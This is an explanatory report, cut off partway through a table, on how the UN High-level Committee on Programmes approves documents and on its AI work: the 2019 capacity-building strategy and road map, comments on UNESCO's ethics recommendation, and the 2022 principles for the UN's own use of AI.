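# The UN High-Level Committee on Programmes and its work on frontier technologies and AI

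## What the committee is and how a document passes through it

The High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP) brings together senior officials from the organizations of the United Nations system twice a year to align their organizations' policies. The committee dates from 27 October 2000. It reports to the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB), where the heads of the same organizations meet under the UN Secretary-General. HLCP has worked on artificial intelligence since 2017 and has produced a strategy for helping countries build up AI capacity (2019), a set of principles for the UN's own use of AI (2022) and a white paper on AI governance (2024).

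These documents do not bind anyone the way a treaty binds a government. Their authority depends on who agreed to them and what those people had the power to agree to.

### The UN system and its coordinating board

The UN system is a loose group of organizations with no single head. The *FAQ* of the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB) lists 31 member organizations: the UN itself, 12 funds and programmes such as the children's fund UNICEF, 15 specialized agencies and three related organizations. The specialized agencies include the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the education, science and culture organization UNESCO, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Each agency has its own constitution, mandate, governing bodies and budget. The head of ITU, for example, answers to its member states, who meet in its conference and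 council, and the UN Secretary-General cannot order ITU to change its policy. According to CEB statistics, the UN system employed 120,635 people in 2025 and took in $62.9 billion.

Governments saw early on that this arrangement would need coordination. In 1946 the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), one of the UN's main bodies of member states, set up a standing committee of executive heads, which later became CEB. One of its tasks was to coordinate the programmes that the governing bodies had approved. Under this wording, the governing bodies approve programmes first, and the executive heads then try to make them fit together.

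CEB still works this way. Only executive heads attend its sessions, which take place twice a year and have a short, broad agenda. CEB's *Summary of deliberations* (2026) covers a two-day session in October 2025 with three themes: the state of the world, the effect of economic disruption on the Sustainable Development Goals, and the Secretary-General's UN80 reform programme. Two committees below the board do much of the detailed work. HLCP deals with policy and programmes, and the High-level Committee on Management (HLCM) deals with administration, staff and internal technology.

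The two committees differ slightly in standing. Under CEB's *Terms of Reference of the High Level Committee on Management* (2022), HLCM acts "on behalf of and in the name of CEB" on administrative matters that affect the member organizations. HLCP's terms contain no such phrase. HLCP's members have authority from their own executive heads to take decisions, but the committee has no general authority to act in CEB's name. Both committees work on AI. HLCP handles advice to countries, HLCM handles the software on UN officials' laptops, and both deal with the ethics of the UN's own use of AI.

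### Coherence, command and law-making

HLCP aims for what is usually called "policy coherence", which means that organizations with separate mandates and governing bodies take compatible positions and do not duplicate one another's work. For example, if WHO and ITU both advise health ministries on AI, their advice is coherent if a ministry can follow both sets of it at once. No official sits above both organizations, so no one can settle the advice by command.

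Coherence is also different from law-making, which governments do through treaties, General Assembly resolutions and the decisions of an agency's governing conference. HLCP's members are staff, and they mostly work out how to do what governments have already asked for. In its annual report for 2025, CEB (2026) calls itself a coordinating body whose activities conform to intergovernmental mandates. That report goes to ECOSOC, and the Committee for Programme and Coordination (CPC), a body of member states, also studies it. Governments therefore review the work afterwards and in summary.

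New subjects are harder when governments have so far asked for little on them. AI was arguably such a subject in 2017, and HLCP's mandate allows the committee to take up such subjects.

### The terms of reference

CEB's *Updated terms of reference of the High-level Committee on Programmes* (2021) gives HLCP two functions. The first is to foster coherence and coordination across the system as organizations jointly carry out mandates that governments have already adopted, such as the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development or the outcome of a summit. The second is to scan for emerging issues that need a system-wide response. HLCP can then develop common strategies, advise CEB on what deserves its attention, or give officials a place to think a problem through. The terms call for a balance between "think tank" discussions and "tangible products".

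HLCP did its 2017 to 2020 work, including the strategy on AI capacity, under an earlier version of its terms, which CEB (2008) published as an annex to a session report. That version already included the two functions in shorter form. It also directed HLCP towards policy areas "for which no lead agency has been identified", which suited AI because several agencies could claim the subject but none led on it.

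One change in wording is relevant to AI. In 2008, HLCP was to elaborate common strategies and policies "in response to emerging issues and challenges". The corresponding line from 2021 replaces "policies" with "policy approaches" and ends with "in line with intergovernmental mandates". On paper, this ties the scanning function more closely to what governments have already requested. It is hard to tell from the texts alone whether this changed anything in practice.

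The 2021 revision came out of a review in which members discussed, among other things, how HLCP develops its products and what happens to them afterwards. The review also produced new operating modalities, the committee's working rules, which the procedure below follows. Work before 2021 followed rules from 2008, so the exact deadlines may not apply to it.

### From agenda item to finished document

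HLCP's members are senior staff responsible for policy, programme planning and development, normally one from each organization. The chair can admit representatives of other UN entities as participants and invite guests for particular items. HLCP holds two regular sessions a year and must meet at least four weeks before CEB does. In 2026 HLCP met in March, HLCM in April and CEB in May.

The process starts with the agenda, which the HLCP secretariat drafts under the chair's guidance and in consultation with the committee. A subject can come from an earlier CEB or HLCP decision, a mandate that governments have addressed to CEB, the Secretary-General's priorities, a member's proposal or another coordinating body. HLCP and HLCM can also take up a subject together. Under the 2021 modalities, issues should be relevant across the UN system, forward-looking and in demand, and should not duplicate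 existing initiatives.

Most items then get their own workstream, run by one or more UN organizations called lead entities. A lead entity maps what the rest of the UN system is already doing, consults the other organizations and drafts the document, often with a task force or working group of technical experts. These groups are meant to be temporary. One was the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, which ITU and UNESCO led from 2020 to 2025. HLCP has also set up longer-lived bodies, such as UN-Water and UN-Energy. Outside experts, companies and civil society groups can take part when members find it useful.

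After HLCP has finished with the document, the lead entity is supposed to guide its implementation and find the people and money for it. Finding both has become harder. According to FICSA's *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management*, an account by a federation of UN staff associations, HLCM's finance network projected in 2026 that the system's total revenue would fall by about 21 per cent between 2024 and 2027.

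Ideally, the lead entity sends its draft to the secretariat four weeks before the session. The secretariat must circulate all papers at least two weeks before the session. A paper for decision, such as a concept note or progress report, should be no more than five pages, excluding annexes. A product going to CEB for endorsement has no fixed limit but should be as short as possible. The lead entity must fully consult all relevant organizations before it finalizes a draft, presumably because two weeks is not long for a large organization to form a view on a long strategy.

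At the session, the lead entity has five minutes to present. In the open discussion that follows, members should speak from the standpoint of the whole UN system and avoid long accounts of their own organization's activities. The chair then states what HLCP has decided, what it is referring to CEB and who will take the matter forward. This summary is very important because the modalities contain no voting procedure.

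The Secretary-General, as chair of CEB, appoints the chair of HLCP for a renewable two-year term. Three people have held the post since 2017, and each headed a UN organization when appointed: Margaret Chan led WHO, Guy Ryder the International Labour Organization, and Inger Andersen the UN Environment Programme. CEB's page *High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP)* listed Andersen as the current chair in July 2026.

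After the session, the secretariat writes a short report of the discussion and conclusions. HLCP reviews the report, which then goes to CEB for endorsement.

### Approval and endorsement

HLCP's senior officials first approve a document, which means they have decided it is ready to go to CEB. CEB's executive heads then endorse it if they decide to adopt it. Under the four-week rule, about a month or more normally passes between an HLCP session and the next CEB session.

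A document that HLCP approves remains a draft until CEB endorses it. In October 2025, according to CEB's *Report of the 50th Session* (2025), HLCP approved "draft" common messages on demographic change and a "draft" common approach to transnational organized crime. At the same session it considered the final report of the AI working group, which is a weaker step than approval. An item's inclusion in a session report therefore does not mean that HLCP approved it or that CEB adopted it.

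The UN's own usage causes some of the confusion. HLCP's report of its 2008 session describes the committee as "endorsing" a list of actions on disaster risk, at a stage that would count as approval in the sense above. UN-Energy describes CEB as the body that "approves policy statements on behalf of the United Nations system as a whole". Checking which body acted is safer than relying on the verb.

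HLCP approval and CEB endorsement also differ somewhat in substance. An HLCP member makes decisions with authority delegated by an executive head, who can still raise concerns when the document reaches CEB. Once CEB endorses the document, the executive heads have taken the position themselves, and an official who wants to ignore it has to explain why their own executive head agreed to it.

### What endorsement can require

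Even after CEB endorses a document, executive heads can make only the commitments they have the authority to make. Under paragraph 6 of the 2021 terms, HLCP operates "within the framework of the constituent instruments of member organizations" (their founding treaties or statutes) and within the agreements that link the UN to the specialized agencies, the World Bank and the IMF. The 2008 terms had the same clause, so it covered all the AI work from the start. The clause formally limits HLCP and not CEB, but endorsement does not lift the limit. CEB describes its executive heads as pursuing common priorities while ensuring that each organization keeps its independent mandate.

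Endorsement can commit an executive head to use a common strategy in planning, issue guidance to staff, or join a shared project that the existing mandate and budget allow. It cannot widen a mandate, move money that a governing body has assigned elsewhere, or oblige governments to act. An organization faces no penalty for doing little and can stand aside altogether, as the IMF did in 2019. HLCP "may" receive updates on implementation, with an emphasis on clearing bottlenecks, and the secretariat helps with follow-up when the lead entities ask.

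The 2008 disaster-risk item shows these limits. The paper before HLCP suggested that organizations reallocate resources to the subject. According to the session report, some of them, including the Food and Agriculture Organization, were not in a position to do so. HLCP amended the third recommendation, and the third agreed action was for organizations to "seek to reallocate resources as feasible". Organizations had to go to their own executive boards for a change of mandate, so another action was for them to check their mandates against the international framework on disasters and, "if necessary", to request that the boards consider changes.

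The UN Committee for Programme and Coordination (CPC) considered CEB's annual report for 2024 on 21 May 2025. The report (CEB, 2025) described, among much else, CEB's growing efforts towards the responsible use of AI across the UN system. According to CPC's *Draft report* (2025), one delegation, which the record does not name, favoured stronger coordination but stressed that nobody should impose system-wide approaches on UN organizations without the consent of their governing bodies. This was the delegation's own view and not a CPC recommendation.

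Read with paragraph 6, the remark can mean two things. If the emphasis is on "impose", the delegation was describing the existing arrangement, since HLCP cannot impose anything. If the emphasis is on "consent", the delegation was asking for something new. Executive heads agree to HLCP documents under mandates that their governing bodies gave them earlier, and the governing bodies do not usually consent to each document. If every governing body had to agree first, each document would have to go through dozens of boards and conferences, and a paper on a fast-moving technology would probably be approved too late to be useful. The single sentence in the record does not show which meaning the delegation intended.

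Other delegations at the same meeting took the opposite position. According to the UN Committee for Programme and Coordination, one saw room for more collaboration across the system and greater efficiency. Another was concerned about redundancy among more than 700 AI initiatives under way in UN organizations, and wanted all such efforts to stay within existing resources and have clear metrics. HLCP can help organizations find out where their projects overlap, but the decision to give one up stays with each organization and its governing body.

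## From frontier technologies to a strategy on AI capacity, 2017 to 2019

HLCP's work on AI grew out of a broader discussion of global trends. At its thirty-third session, on 16 and 17 March 2017, the committee looked for subjects that concerned the whole UN system. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its thirty-third session* (2017), members sorted these subjects into social, economic, ecological, technological and political disruptions. AI came under technology, along with automation, drones and geoengineering. Members agreed unanimously that climate change had to remain a top priority, but reached no such agreement about AI.

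Robert Kirkpatrick, director of the UN data initiative Global Pulse, told the session that AI was critical to the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets governments have set for 2030, but that automation threatened jobs in many sectors. He also mentioned the view that AI could pose an existential threat to humanity. Members thought that governments and international bodies had fallen well behind companies and other private actors, and they wanted the UN to help fill the "governance vacuum".

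Two years later HLCP approved a strategy for helping developing countries, especially their poorest people, to use and manage AI. None of its measures concerns an existential threat, and it leaves most questions of ethics and governance to other bodies. After the first discussion, HLCP took four more sessions to arrive at the strategy, which is much narrower in scope than that discussion was.

### Four papers on frontier technologies

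After the UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) discussed global trends in April 2017, the Secretary-General asked its members to examine four "frontier technologies" in November: AI, cyberspace, biotechnology and new weaponry. HLCP had to prepare for the November discussion. It met in Geneva on 26 and 27 September, and CEB's *Report of the High-Level Committee on Programmes at its thirty-fourth session* (2017) covers four draft papers, each from a different part of the UN.

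The United Nations University proposed common principles for what it called "cyberprevention", along with a study of how peacekeeping and mediation techniques might apply to cyberspace. UNESCO argued that the UN should act as a neutral broker of ethics and standards for biotechnology. The UN's disarmament office warned that AI, cyberspace and biotechnology already had military uses, and suggested studying the consequences with academics and industry. HLCP broadly supported these three papers and sent them to CEB, but did not commission further work on them.

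The Committee did commission further work on AI. ITU had prepared the AI paper with 26 other entities, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin presented it. The paper contained about ten proposals. Some were for dialogue, including a panel of experts and a mechanism for UN organizations to work together, and others were for research, including a common UN position on AI. The rest were for capacity and shared knowledge, and consisted of a capacity-building programme for developing countries, repositories of data, AI standards and a global fund. Nothing in the record of the session suggests that members saw the programme for developing countries as the main proposal.

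Members broadly supported the common position and a general strategy for the UN's engagement on frontier technologies. They also backed the expert panel, which would advise the Secretary-General and the heads of UN organizations. They supported these proposals partly because private companies were driving AI development and they did not think the UN could assume that anyone would ask it to help set the rules.

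Two proposals divided members. One was a universal repository in which organizations would share data. Members agreed that the UN's data were fragmented, but several opposed a centralized approach over security and privacy concerns. The idea would also have needed a feasibility study first. The other proposal was a "global fund for artificial intelligence for good". Several members pointed out that there were already many global funds and that each new one fragmented the funding further. Some recalled similar undertakings in other fields that had failed. One suggestion was to offer grants for solving a specific public policy problem instead, with a focus on young people.

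HLCP asked ITU to look more closely at how the UN system could respond coherently to AI and to report back at the next session.

### How capacity development became the subject

In October 2017 the secretariat of the UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) asked UN organizations about their existing work on frontier issues. The resulting *CEB Survey on Frontier Issues* (2017) covers 60 activities on AI from 31 entities. The largest group, 18 activities, was mainly research. Only two were mainly capacity development or technical assistance, although 21 listed capacity-building among their outputs. There was little work on rules and standards outside autonomous vehicles. The secretariat had asked only for each organization's most substantial work and warned against drawing conclusions from the survey alone. Still, the survey suggests that UN organizations were mostly studying AI and trying it out,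 and that few had a project whose main purpose was to help governments with it.

The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB) met on 8 and 9 November 2017 and divided up the work. According to CEB, the Secretary-General would lead public advocacy and might convene a high-level panel of experts, in consultation with member states. A separate plan would help member states deal with the effects of new technologies on peace and security. UN organizations would continue helping to shape norms within their own mandates. HLCP's main task was a "deep dive" analysis of how frontier technologies affected the Sustainable Development Goals.

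This was probably the most important step in narrowing HLCP's scope. The expert panel had gone to the Secretary-General and weapons had gone elsewhere, which left HLCP with development. At the committee's meeting on 9 and 10 April 2018, its chair, Guy Ryder, explained that CEB's guidance had focused its AI work on capacity-building. The agenda now included deep dives on AI and on how work, education and food would change, but none on cyberspace, biotechnology or weaponry.

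ITU brought a new paper with a three-step plan to this session, the thirty-fifth. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its thirty-fifth session* (2018), the UN system would first agree on a common position and shared principles to guide its help to member states. It would then use the principles to write a framework for joint action, and finally use the framework to develop recommendations and concrete actions towards a capacity-building programme for developing countries.

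Members supported the plan but worried about its pace, since AI was changing quickly and each step depended on the one before. They asked ITU to speed up all three steps and decided to commission further analyses in parallel. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, offered to write one on developing countries.

In September 2017, members wanted a common UN position on AI itself. By April 2018, that position had become part of the first step in a plan on AI capacity, and the final strategy describes that step only as "shared guiding principles". Most of those principles concern how UN organizations should run their own AI projects.

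### HLCP sends the road map back

ITU presented an interim draft of the strategy at HLCP's thirty-sixth session, held in Rome on 9 and 10 October 2018. The draft consisted of principles, a framework of goals and a "road map" of commitments and measures. HLCP approved the principles and the framework but not the road map. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its thirty-sixth session* (2018), members found some of the proposed measures too focused on building the UN's own capacity, too technical, or likely to duplicate other work. They asked ITU to set priorities, focus on developing countries' needs and bring a full draft to the next session.

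UNCTAD's paper, which HLCP had discussed earlier in the same session, shaped this request. In it, UNCTAD examined new technologies from the standpoint of the "bottom billion", which the final strategy defines as people living in extreme poverty in low- and middle-income developing countries. UNCTAD saw a chance for poor countries to skip stages of development, but also a risk that new technologies would widen inequality and leave the poorest further behind. HLCP wanted all its work on frontier issues to take account of this analysis.

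Putting these people first in an AI strategy is in some tension with what HLCP noted in April 2018, while discussing the future of work: that the least developed countries were unlikely to feel the effects of the "fourth industrial revolution" in the near term. That may explain why the final road map starts with broadband rather than anything specific to AI.

ITU's revision only partly addressed the criticisms. The road map now uses the phrase "bottom billion" throughout and states priorities for its measures. But one of the nine commitments is still to improve the UN's own expertise in AI, through staff training, annual surveys and visits to AI companies. According to a footnote, some of these actions may belong to HLCM, and ITU's draft includes them "for completeness".

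### Approval, endorsement and the IMF's exception

HLCP approved the strategy and two companion strategies at its thirty-seventh session, in New York on 8 and 9 April 2019. The International Labour Organization had led the one on the future of work, and UNESCO and UNICEF had led the one on learning and education. HLCP wanted the three to fit together, and the AI road map refers readers to the other two for details on schooling and retraining.

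Outside experts contributed substantially to the AI strategy. At ITU's request, Ryan Budish and Urs Gasser of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society wrote an independent contribution in August 2018 that served as a basis for the draft. HLCP then invited Budish to comment on the final version. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its thirty-seventh session* (2019), he urged the UN to start collecting data immediately so that it would have a baseline for measuring AI's social effects. This was useful advice, but Budish had helped shape the document, so his comments were not an independent review. HLCP also heard from Malavika Jayaram of the research group Digital Asia Hub, who wanted the UN to put human rights at the centre of the debate on AI.

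CEB's executive heads endorsed the strategy at their meeting on 9 and 10 May 2019, but the IMF opted out. A footnote in the UN Chief Executives Board's *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map* (2019) gives the IMF's reasons as the scope of its mandate and its "specific legal status", and mentions no disagreement with the content. This explanation is plausible because the IMF deals mainly with monetary and financial stability, and little in the road map falls within that area. The opt-out had little practical effect, since endorsement obliged no one to carry out a particular measure.

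### What the strategy contains

The twelve-page strategy covers the UN's support for member states and starts with ten principles. Under these, UN organizations should treat AI as a tool for development and deal with its ethical, social and technical problems. Their projects should respect human rights, balance economic, social and environmental goals, take account of people at risk of being left behind, and actively promote gender equality. They should help all member states to act on evidence, with particular attention to developing countries. They should also involve the whole of government and society, build partnerships with companies, universities and civil society, and fit in with other development programmes. CEB endorsed a separate set of ten principles in 2022 for the UN's own use of AI.

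The tenth principle is more specific than the rest. Before using AI in a project, an organization should go through a proper process to check that AI is the right tool and that it has considered other technologies. An official could fail this test, for example by buying a chatbot when a telephone line would have been enough, whereas it is harder to say what would count as failing to be "ambitious and holistic".

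The strategy divides AI capacity into four layers: infrastructure, including internet access and computing power; the data from which AI systems learn; human capital and social capabilities, which cover skills, education and research; and policy, law and human rights. A country can be strong in one layer and weak in another. For example, fast broadband is of limited use to a health ministry that has no digital records.

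ITU sorted the road map's nine commitments, with 30 measures under them, by how much the UN thought it knew. It did not organize the road map by layer, because most measures serve several layers at once.

| Cluster | State of knowledge | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty: act immediately | AI's effects and the steps the UN can take are fairly clear | 1. Infrastructure and national AI strategies; 2. Education and retraining; 3. AI expertise inside the UN |
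| Evolving knowledge: gather evidence and experiment | There are strong hypotheses but too little evidence | 4. Participation of developing countries in AI policy; 5. Exchange of knowledge and access to standards; 6. Open data and AI tools |
| High uncertainty: allow innovation, with guardrails | The technology is too new, its long-term effects too speculative or the possible responses too undeveloped | 7. Local AI innovation and start-ups; 8. Regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products); 9. Ethical and human rights guardrails |

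This is a sensible way to plan under uncertainty, since it separates what an organization can do now from what it should study first. But the strategy gives no evidence for the individual placements, and some are debatable. Retraining workers is in the high-certainty cluster, for example, although it was unclear in 2019 which jobs AI would change.

The road map's sixth commitment belongs to the middle cluster, where the UN had a strong hypothesis and needed more evidence. The hypothesis is that AI systems work only as well as the data they learn from, and the poorest people often generate too little data to reflect their needs. The commitment is therefore to help the UN and member states collect, analyse and share open data, broken down by sex. One of its three measures is a labelling system for the UN's own data sets, which would score each set on how complete, representative and trustworthy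 it is, and on how well it suits different uses of AI. For example, a ministry training a system to predict malaria outbreaks could learn from the label that a data set came mostly from city clinics and would be a poor guide to villages.

This measure also avoids the disagreement of 2017, because organizations can label their data without handing them over to a central repository. The road map also replaces the global fund with smaller ideas, such as templates for business incubators that combine public and private money.

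The measure has no responsible organization, deadline, budget or target, and neither do the other 29. The strategy introduces all 30 as things that the UN system "may consider pursuing", so they are commitments only in a weak sense. ITU and the other organizations were to choose metrics and find interested entities later, in an implementation plan.

### Was the guidance premature?

Some governments had doubts about this work before the strategy existed. When the UN Committee for Programme and Coordination (CPC) discussed CEB's annual report for 2017 on 5 June 2018, one delegation suggested, according to CPC, that it was premature to develop new normative guidance on frontier technologies because member states had not yet had the chance to discuss the issue. A few delegations also found the focus on technology too selective. Most of the discussion was favourable, and CPC did not adopt the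 objection. In its conclusions, it repeated the more general point that CEB's activities should be fully in line with intergovernmental mandates.

The objection carries little weight against the strategy that HLCP approved ten months later. Normative guidance covers how governments or companies ought to develop and use a technology, whereas the strategy mostly sets out how UN organizations should help countries that want to build their capacity. Governments had already asked for such help in the 2030 Agenda. In April 2019 HLCP members called the ethics and governance of AI important but "beyond the scope" of the strategy, and pointed to the Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which was then working on both.

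CEB steered HLCP towards development in November 2017, and HLCP adopted the three-step plan in April 2018, two months before CPC met. HLCP therefore did not narrow the strategy in response to the objection.

Capacity building and norm-setting are also harder to separate than HLCP's members suggested. The ninth commitment was for UN organizations to support work on ethical standards for AI and review existing UN instruments for gaps. The first was for them to advise governments on national AI strategies and make sure that these cover data privacy and the needs of disadvantaged groups. A ministry with few AI experts may well adopt such advice unchanged, and the advice then works much like a norm. The delegation had a point about this part of the strategy, though the measures are too general to settle much.

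### What ITU did with the road map

HLCP members spoke of "a sense of urgency", but the arrangements were modest. ITU proposed a "light-touch approach" that would use existing projects and mechanisms rather than set up new ones. ITU would remain the focal point, and the first step would be a work plan that ranked the measures by priority and named the organizations interested in leading them. The strategy on the future of work went a little further, providing for action plans from individual organizations and an inter-agency steering group to monitor them.

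Preetam Maloor of ITU gave the fullest account of what followed on 29 July 2020, almost 15 months after the endorsement. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020), ITU had been coordinating related initiatives through the UN organizations that support its annual AI for Good summit. It was also mapping the UN's existing AI projects against the road map to find gaps and decide what to do next. With the UN Environment Programme and other partners, it was taking stock of AI resources inside and outside the UN. A third compendium of UN activities on AI was forthcoming.

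All of this was preparation, and Maloor reported no completed measures. He also did not mention the work plan that was supposed to come first. The pandemic had forced HLCP to cancel its spring session, which may explain some of the delay. The light-touch approach probably explains more of it, because it left each measure to whichever organizations were interested.

ITU was due to present the mapping and the gap analysis at HLCP's fortieth session. The committee held that session online on 1 and 14 October 2020, with AI on the agenda, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fortieth session* (2020). There it decided to create the inter-agency working group on AI. One of the group's four tasks was to help member states with capacity-building, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial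 Intelligence (2020-2025)*, so the road map's subject passed to a body with a wider remit.

The number of AI projects in the UN system has grown since then. The 2020 compendium covered around 260 cases and projects, according to ITU's *UN AI actions*. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists 729, from 53 entities. These figures don't show that the strategy caused the increase from the 60 activities of 2017, because the 2017 survey was never meant to be complete and interest in AI would have grown in any case. The compendium is also weak evidence that the strategy was implemented. It looks like the annual survey that the road map calls for under its third commitment, but ITU was already compiling one in October 2018, before HLCP had approved the road map. A count of projects also cannot show whether a developing country's ministry now has the data, staff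 or laws that it lacked in 2019.

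## Ethics: advice to UNESCO and principles for the UN's own use of AI

HLCP left most ethical questions out of its 2019 strategy. It returned to them in 2020, when it commented on UNESCO's draft of a global recommendation to governments on the ethics of AI. In 2022 it approved ten principles for how UN organizations should use AI themselves. The difference in audience matters because executive heads can tell their own staff how to use AI but can only advise governments.

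### Comments on UNESCO's draft

UNESCO's member states asked for a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2019. According to CEB, it was to be non-binding, and UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 experts to prepare it in their personal capacity. They published a first version in May 2020.

HLCP discussed that version on 29 July 2020, at its first all-virtual meeting. According to India Education Diary's *UN System wide consultation on Ethics of AI*, 37 UN entities attended. UNESCO was closely involved in the UN system's comments on its own draft. It led the twelve-entity group that had prepared joint comments for HLCP to approve. The group also included ITU, the International Labour Organization, UNICEF and the UN human rights office. Gabriela Ramos, an assistant director-general of UNESCO, moderated the meeting, and UNESCO revised the comments afterwards.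 The experts then had to decide what to do with them.

Members broadly supported the comments, but several thought the Recommendation should be bolder and state that the world needed a stronger international legal framework, according to the UN Chief Executives Board. Others wanted more on the environment, gender bias and the duty of companies to check their systems for harm. One member asked for references to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, since children will live with AI for longer than anyone else.

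Members wanted the experts to define or explain terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "ethics", because ambiguity could make the Recommendation hard to carry out. Ramos replied that the UN system might have no acceptable definition of either term, and that trying to write one could distract from the Recommendation. Both concerns were reasonable. It is hard for a government to regulate something it can't identify, but a definition based on the software of 2020 might not have fitted the chatbots of 2023 well.

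In the final comments, CEB's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020), the drafting group asked for definitions or better explanations. But it conceded that AI and ethics were especially hard to define, and warned against tying the text too closely to current technology.

In its 29 paragraphs of comments, the drafting group wanted a narrower scope, a shorter list of values and fewer policy actions, so that governments could put the Recommendation into practice quickly. But it also wanted more on migrants, prisoners, stateless people, monopolies, animal welfare and food safety. This tension probably comes from writing jointly, since each organization can add its own concern and has little reason to remove another's.

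The most useful comment was about conflicts between ethical principles. For example, a larger data set can make an AI system less biased, but collecting it may intrude on people's privacy. The drafting group asked the experts to make clearer how to handle such conflicts. It suggested human rights law as a guide, along with "social dialogue", which usually means negotiation among governments, employers and workers. It also warned that ranking some principles above others could hurt already vulnerable people.

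The effect of the comments is hard to judge. HLCP's secretary sent them to the experts on 28 August 2020, and UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is dated 7 September. That left little time for large changes, though governments negotiated the text further in 2021. HLCP's chair, Guy Ryder, later said that the comments had "helped to shape" the Recommendation. The adopted text mentions social dialogue as a way of handling tensions between principles, but UN organizations had also sent UNESCO their own comments, so the phrase may not have come from HLCP's.

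### How wide should the working group be?

At the July meeting, HLCP also considered a proposal for an inter-agency working group. Members liked the idea but disagreed about the group's scope. One option was to limit it to the ethics of AI, and another was to add related subjects such as data protection and environmental effects. Some members suggested also covering the ethics of other technologies, including biotechnology and neurotechnology, or broader digital issues such as internet access. HLCP postponed the decision until October.

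In October 2020 HLCP chose to have a group that dealt only with AI but covered both ethics and the capacity work under the 2019 strategy. UNESCO already led on ethics and ITU on capacity, so HLCP asked them to lead the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (IAWG-AI) together. This was a practical compromise, since the two agencies had overlapping claims to the subject. According to the UN Chief Executives Board, members wanted the group to work closely with existing UN processes and with the UN's teams in individual countries. Young UN, a network of UN staff, asked HLCP to involve young people from a wider range of backgrounds, not only "privileged" ones.

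The group first met in March 2021. It agreed its own terms of reference at that meeting, and HLCP later accepted them, according to CEB's *Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The group was to help member states build capacity, exchange information within the UN system, strengthen the system's internal capacity and contribute to existing efforts, according to CEB's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. None of these tasks involved checking how organizations used AI. The group's later workstreams included ethics, education, justice and procurement.

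### From the Recommendation to the principles

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. Much of it consists of policies for governments in areas such as education, health and data governance. A UN agency cannot pass a data protection law or run a country's schools, so the working group had to adapt the text for UN organizations' own use.

UNESCO led the drafting of the UN's own principles with the UN Secretariat's Office of Information and Communications Technology. Both the Recommendation and the UN's document contain ten principles, but the lists differ somewhat. The working group split the Recommendation's single principle of "proportionality and do no harm" in two and dropped one on public awareness and AI literacy. It also replaced a principle on governance by many stakeholders with "inclusion and participation", which is easier for a project manager to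 act on.

HLCP discussed the draft on 28 July 2022, again online. Clare Stark of UNESCO and Lambert Hogenhout of the technology office presented it. Members welcomed that all ten principles included human rights and that they covered the whole life of an AI system, including its purchase. Purchasing matters a great deal because, according to the UN Chief Executives Board, outside developers had built most of the AI systems that UN organizations used.

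When the definition of AI came up again, Stark and Hogenhout answered much as Ramos had in 2020, saying that there was no single definition and that any definition might have to change with the technology. They added that the draft did explain its use of the term, with a reference to the Recommendation.

Members were more concerned about what would happen after approval. They discussed "black-box" systems, whose decisions nobody can properly explain, and when enforcement should begin. Some called for legal accountability and a way to monitor whether organizations were following the principles. One suggestion was to certify AI systems before anyone used them. Members also raised funding. Stark and Hogenhout agreed that it was important but did not say where it would come from. They promised that the working group would turn to practical guidance once CEB had endorsed the principles.

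HLCP approved the draft at the same meeting, on condition that the working group incorporated members' feedback. The record does not list any amendments. The ten principles that CEB endorsed in September 2022 have the same names and order as those in the July draft, so any changes were to the text under those names. CEB's endorsement gave the principles a higher status than some HLCP documents receive. When HLCP approved the draft, it also approved a paper on alternatives to gross domestic product, but sent that paper to CEB only for information.

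### What the ten principles mean

The principles follow the UNESCO Recommendation in describing an AI system as one that processes data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, typically through reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. This is broad enough to include chatbots, translation tools and programs that look for fraud in expense claims.

The principles also take their ethical approach from the Recommendation, which treats ethics as a basis for judging and guiding AI and uses human dignity, well-being and the prevention of harm as its main reference points. An official who follows this approach asks whether a system treats people acceptably, as well as whether it is legal and works. Organizations are supposed to read the principles together with international law and their own policies.

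Suppose a UN agency in a conflict zone has food for 10,000 households and receives 30,000 applications. It is considering an AI system that would use application forms and old survey data to rank households by their predicted risk of hunger. The table lists each principle in CEB's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and the last column shows how it applies to this hypothetical case.

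| Principle | In plain words | What the agency might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do no harm | AI should not cause or worsen harm to people, societies or nature, and organizations should watch for unintended effects | Check whether the ranking misses hungry households or causes tension between villages |
| 2. Defined purpose, necessity and proportionality | Use AI only for a legitimate aim within the mandate, and only as far as that aim requires | Compare the system with a simpler method, such as points for young children and lost income |
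| 3. Safety and security | Look for risks throughout the system's life and reduce them | Stop outsiders from changing scores or stealing the list |
| 4. Fairness and non-discrimination | Prevent bias and share benefits, risks and costs justly | Test whether equally hungry households from different groups get similar ranks |
| 5. Sustainability | Assess environmental, social and economic effects, including on future generations | Consider the system's energy use and whether local staff can maintain it |
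| 6. Right to privacy, data protection and data governance | Respect people's rights over their data and manage the data properly | Collect only what the ranking needs and limit who can see it |
| 7. Human autonomy and oversight | People stay in control and can overrule the system, and as a rule AI does not decide matters of life and death or fundamental rights | Have an official decide who receives food, with the power to depart from the ranking |
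| 8. Transparency and explainability | People can find out that AI played a part in a decision about them, and why the decision went as it did | Tell rejected applicants about the system and explain their rank in their own language |
| 9. Responsibility and accountability | People or organizations answer for decisions made with AI, and someone investigates harm | Put a named official in charge and set up a complaints procedure |
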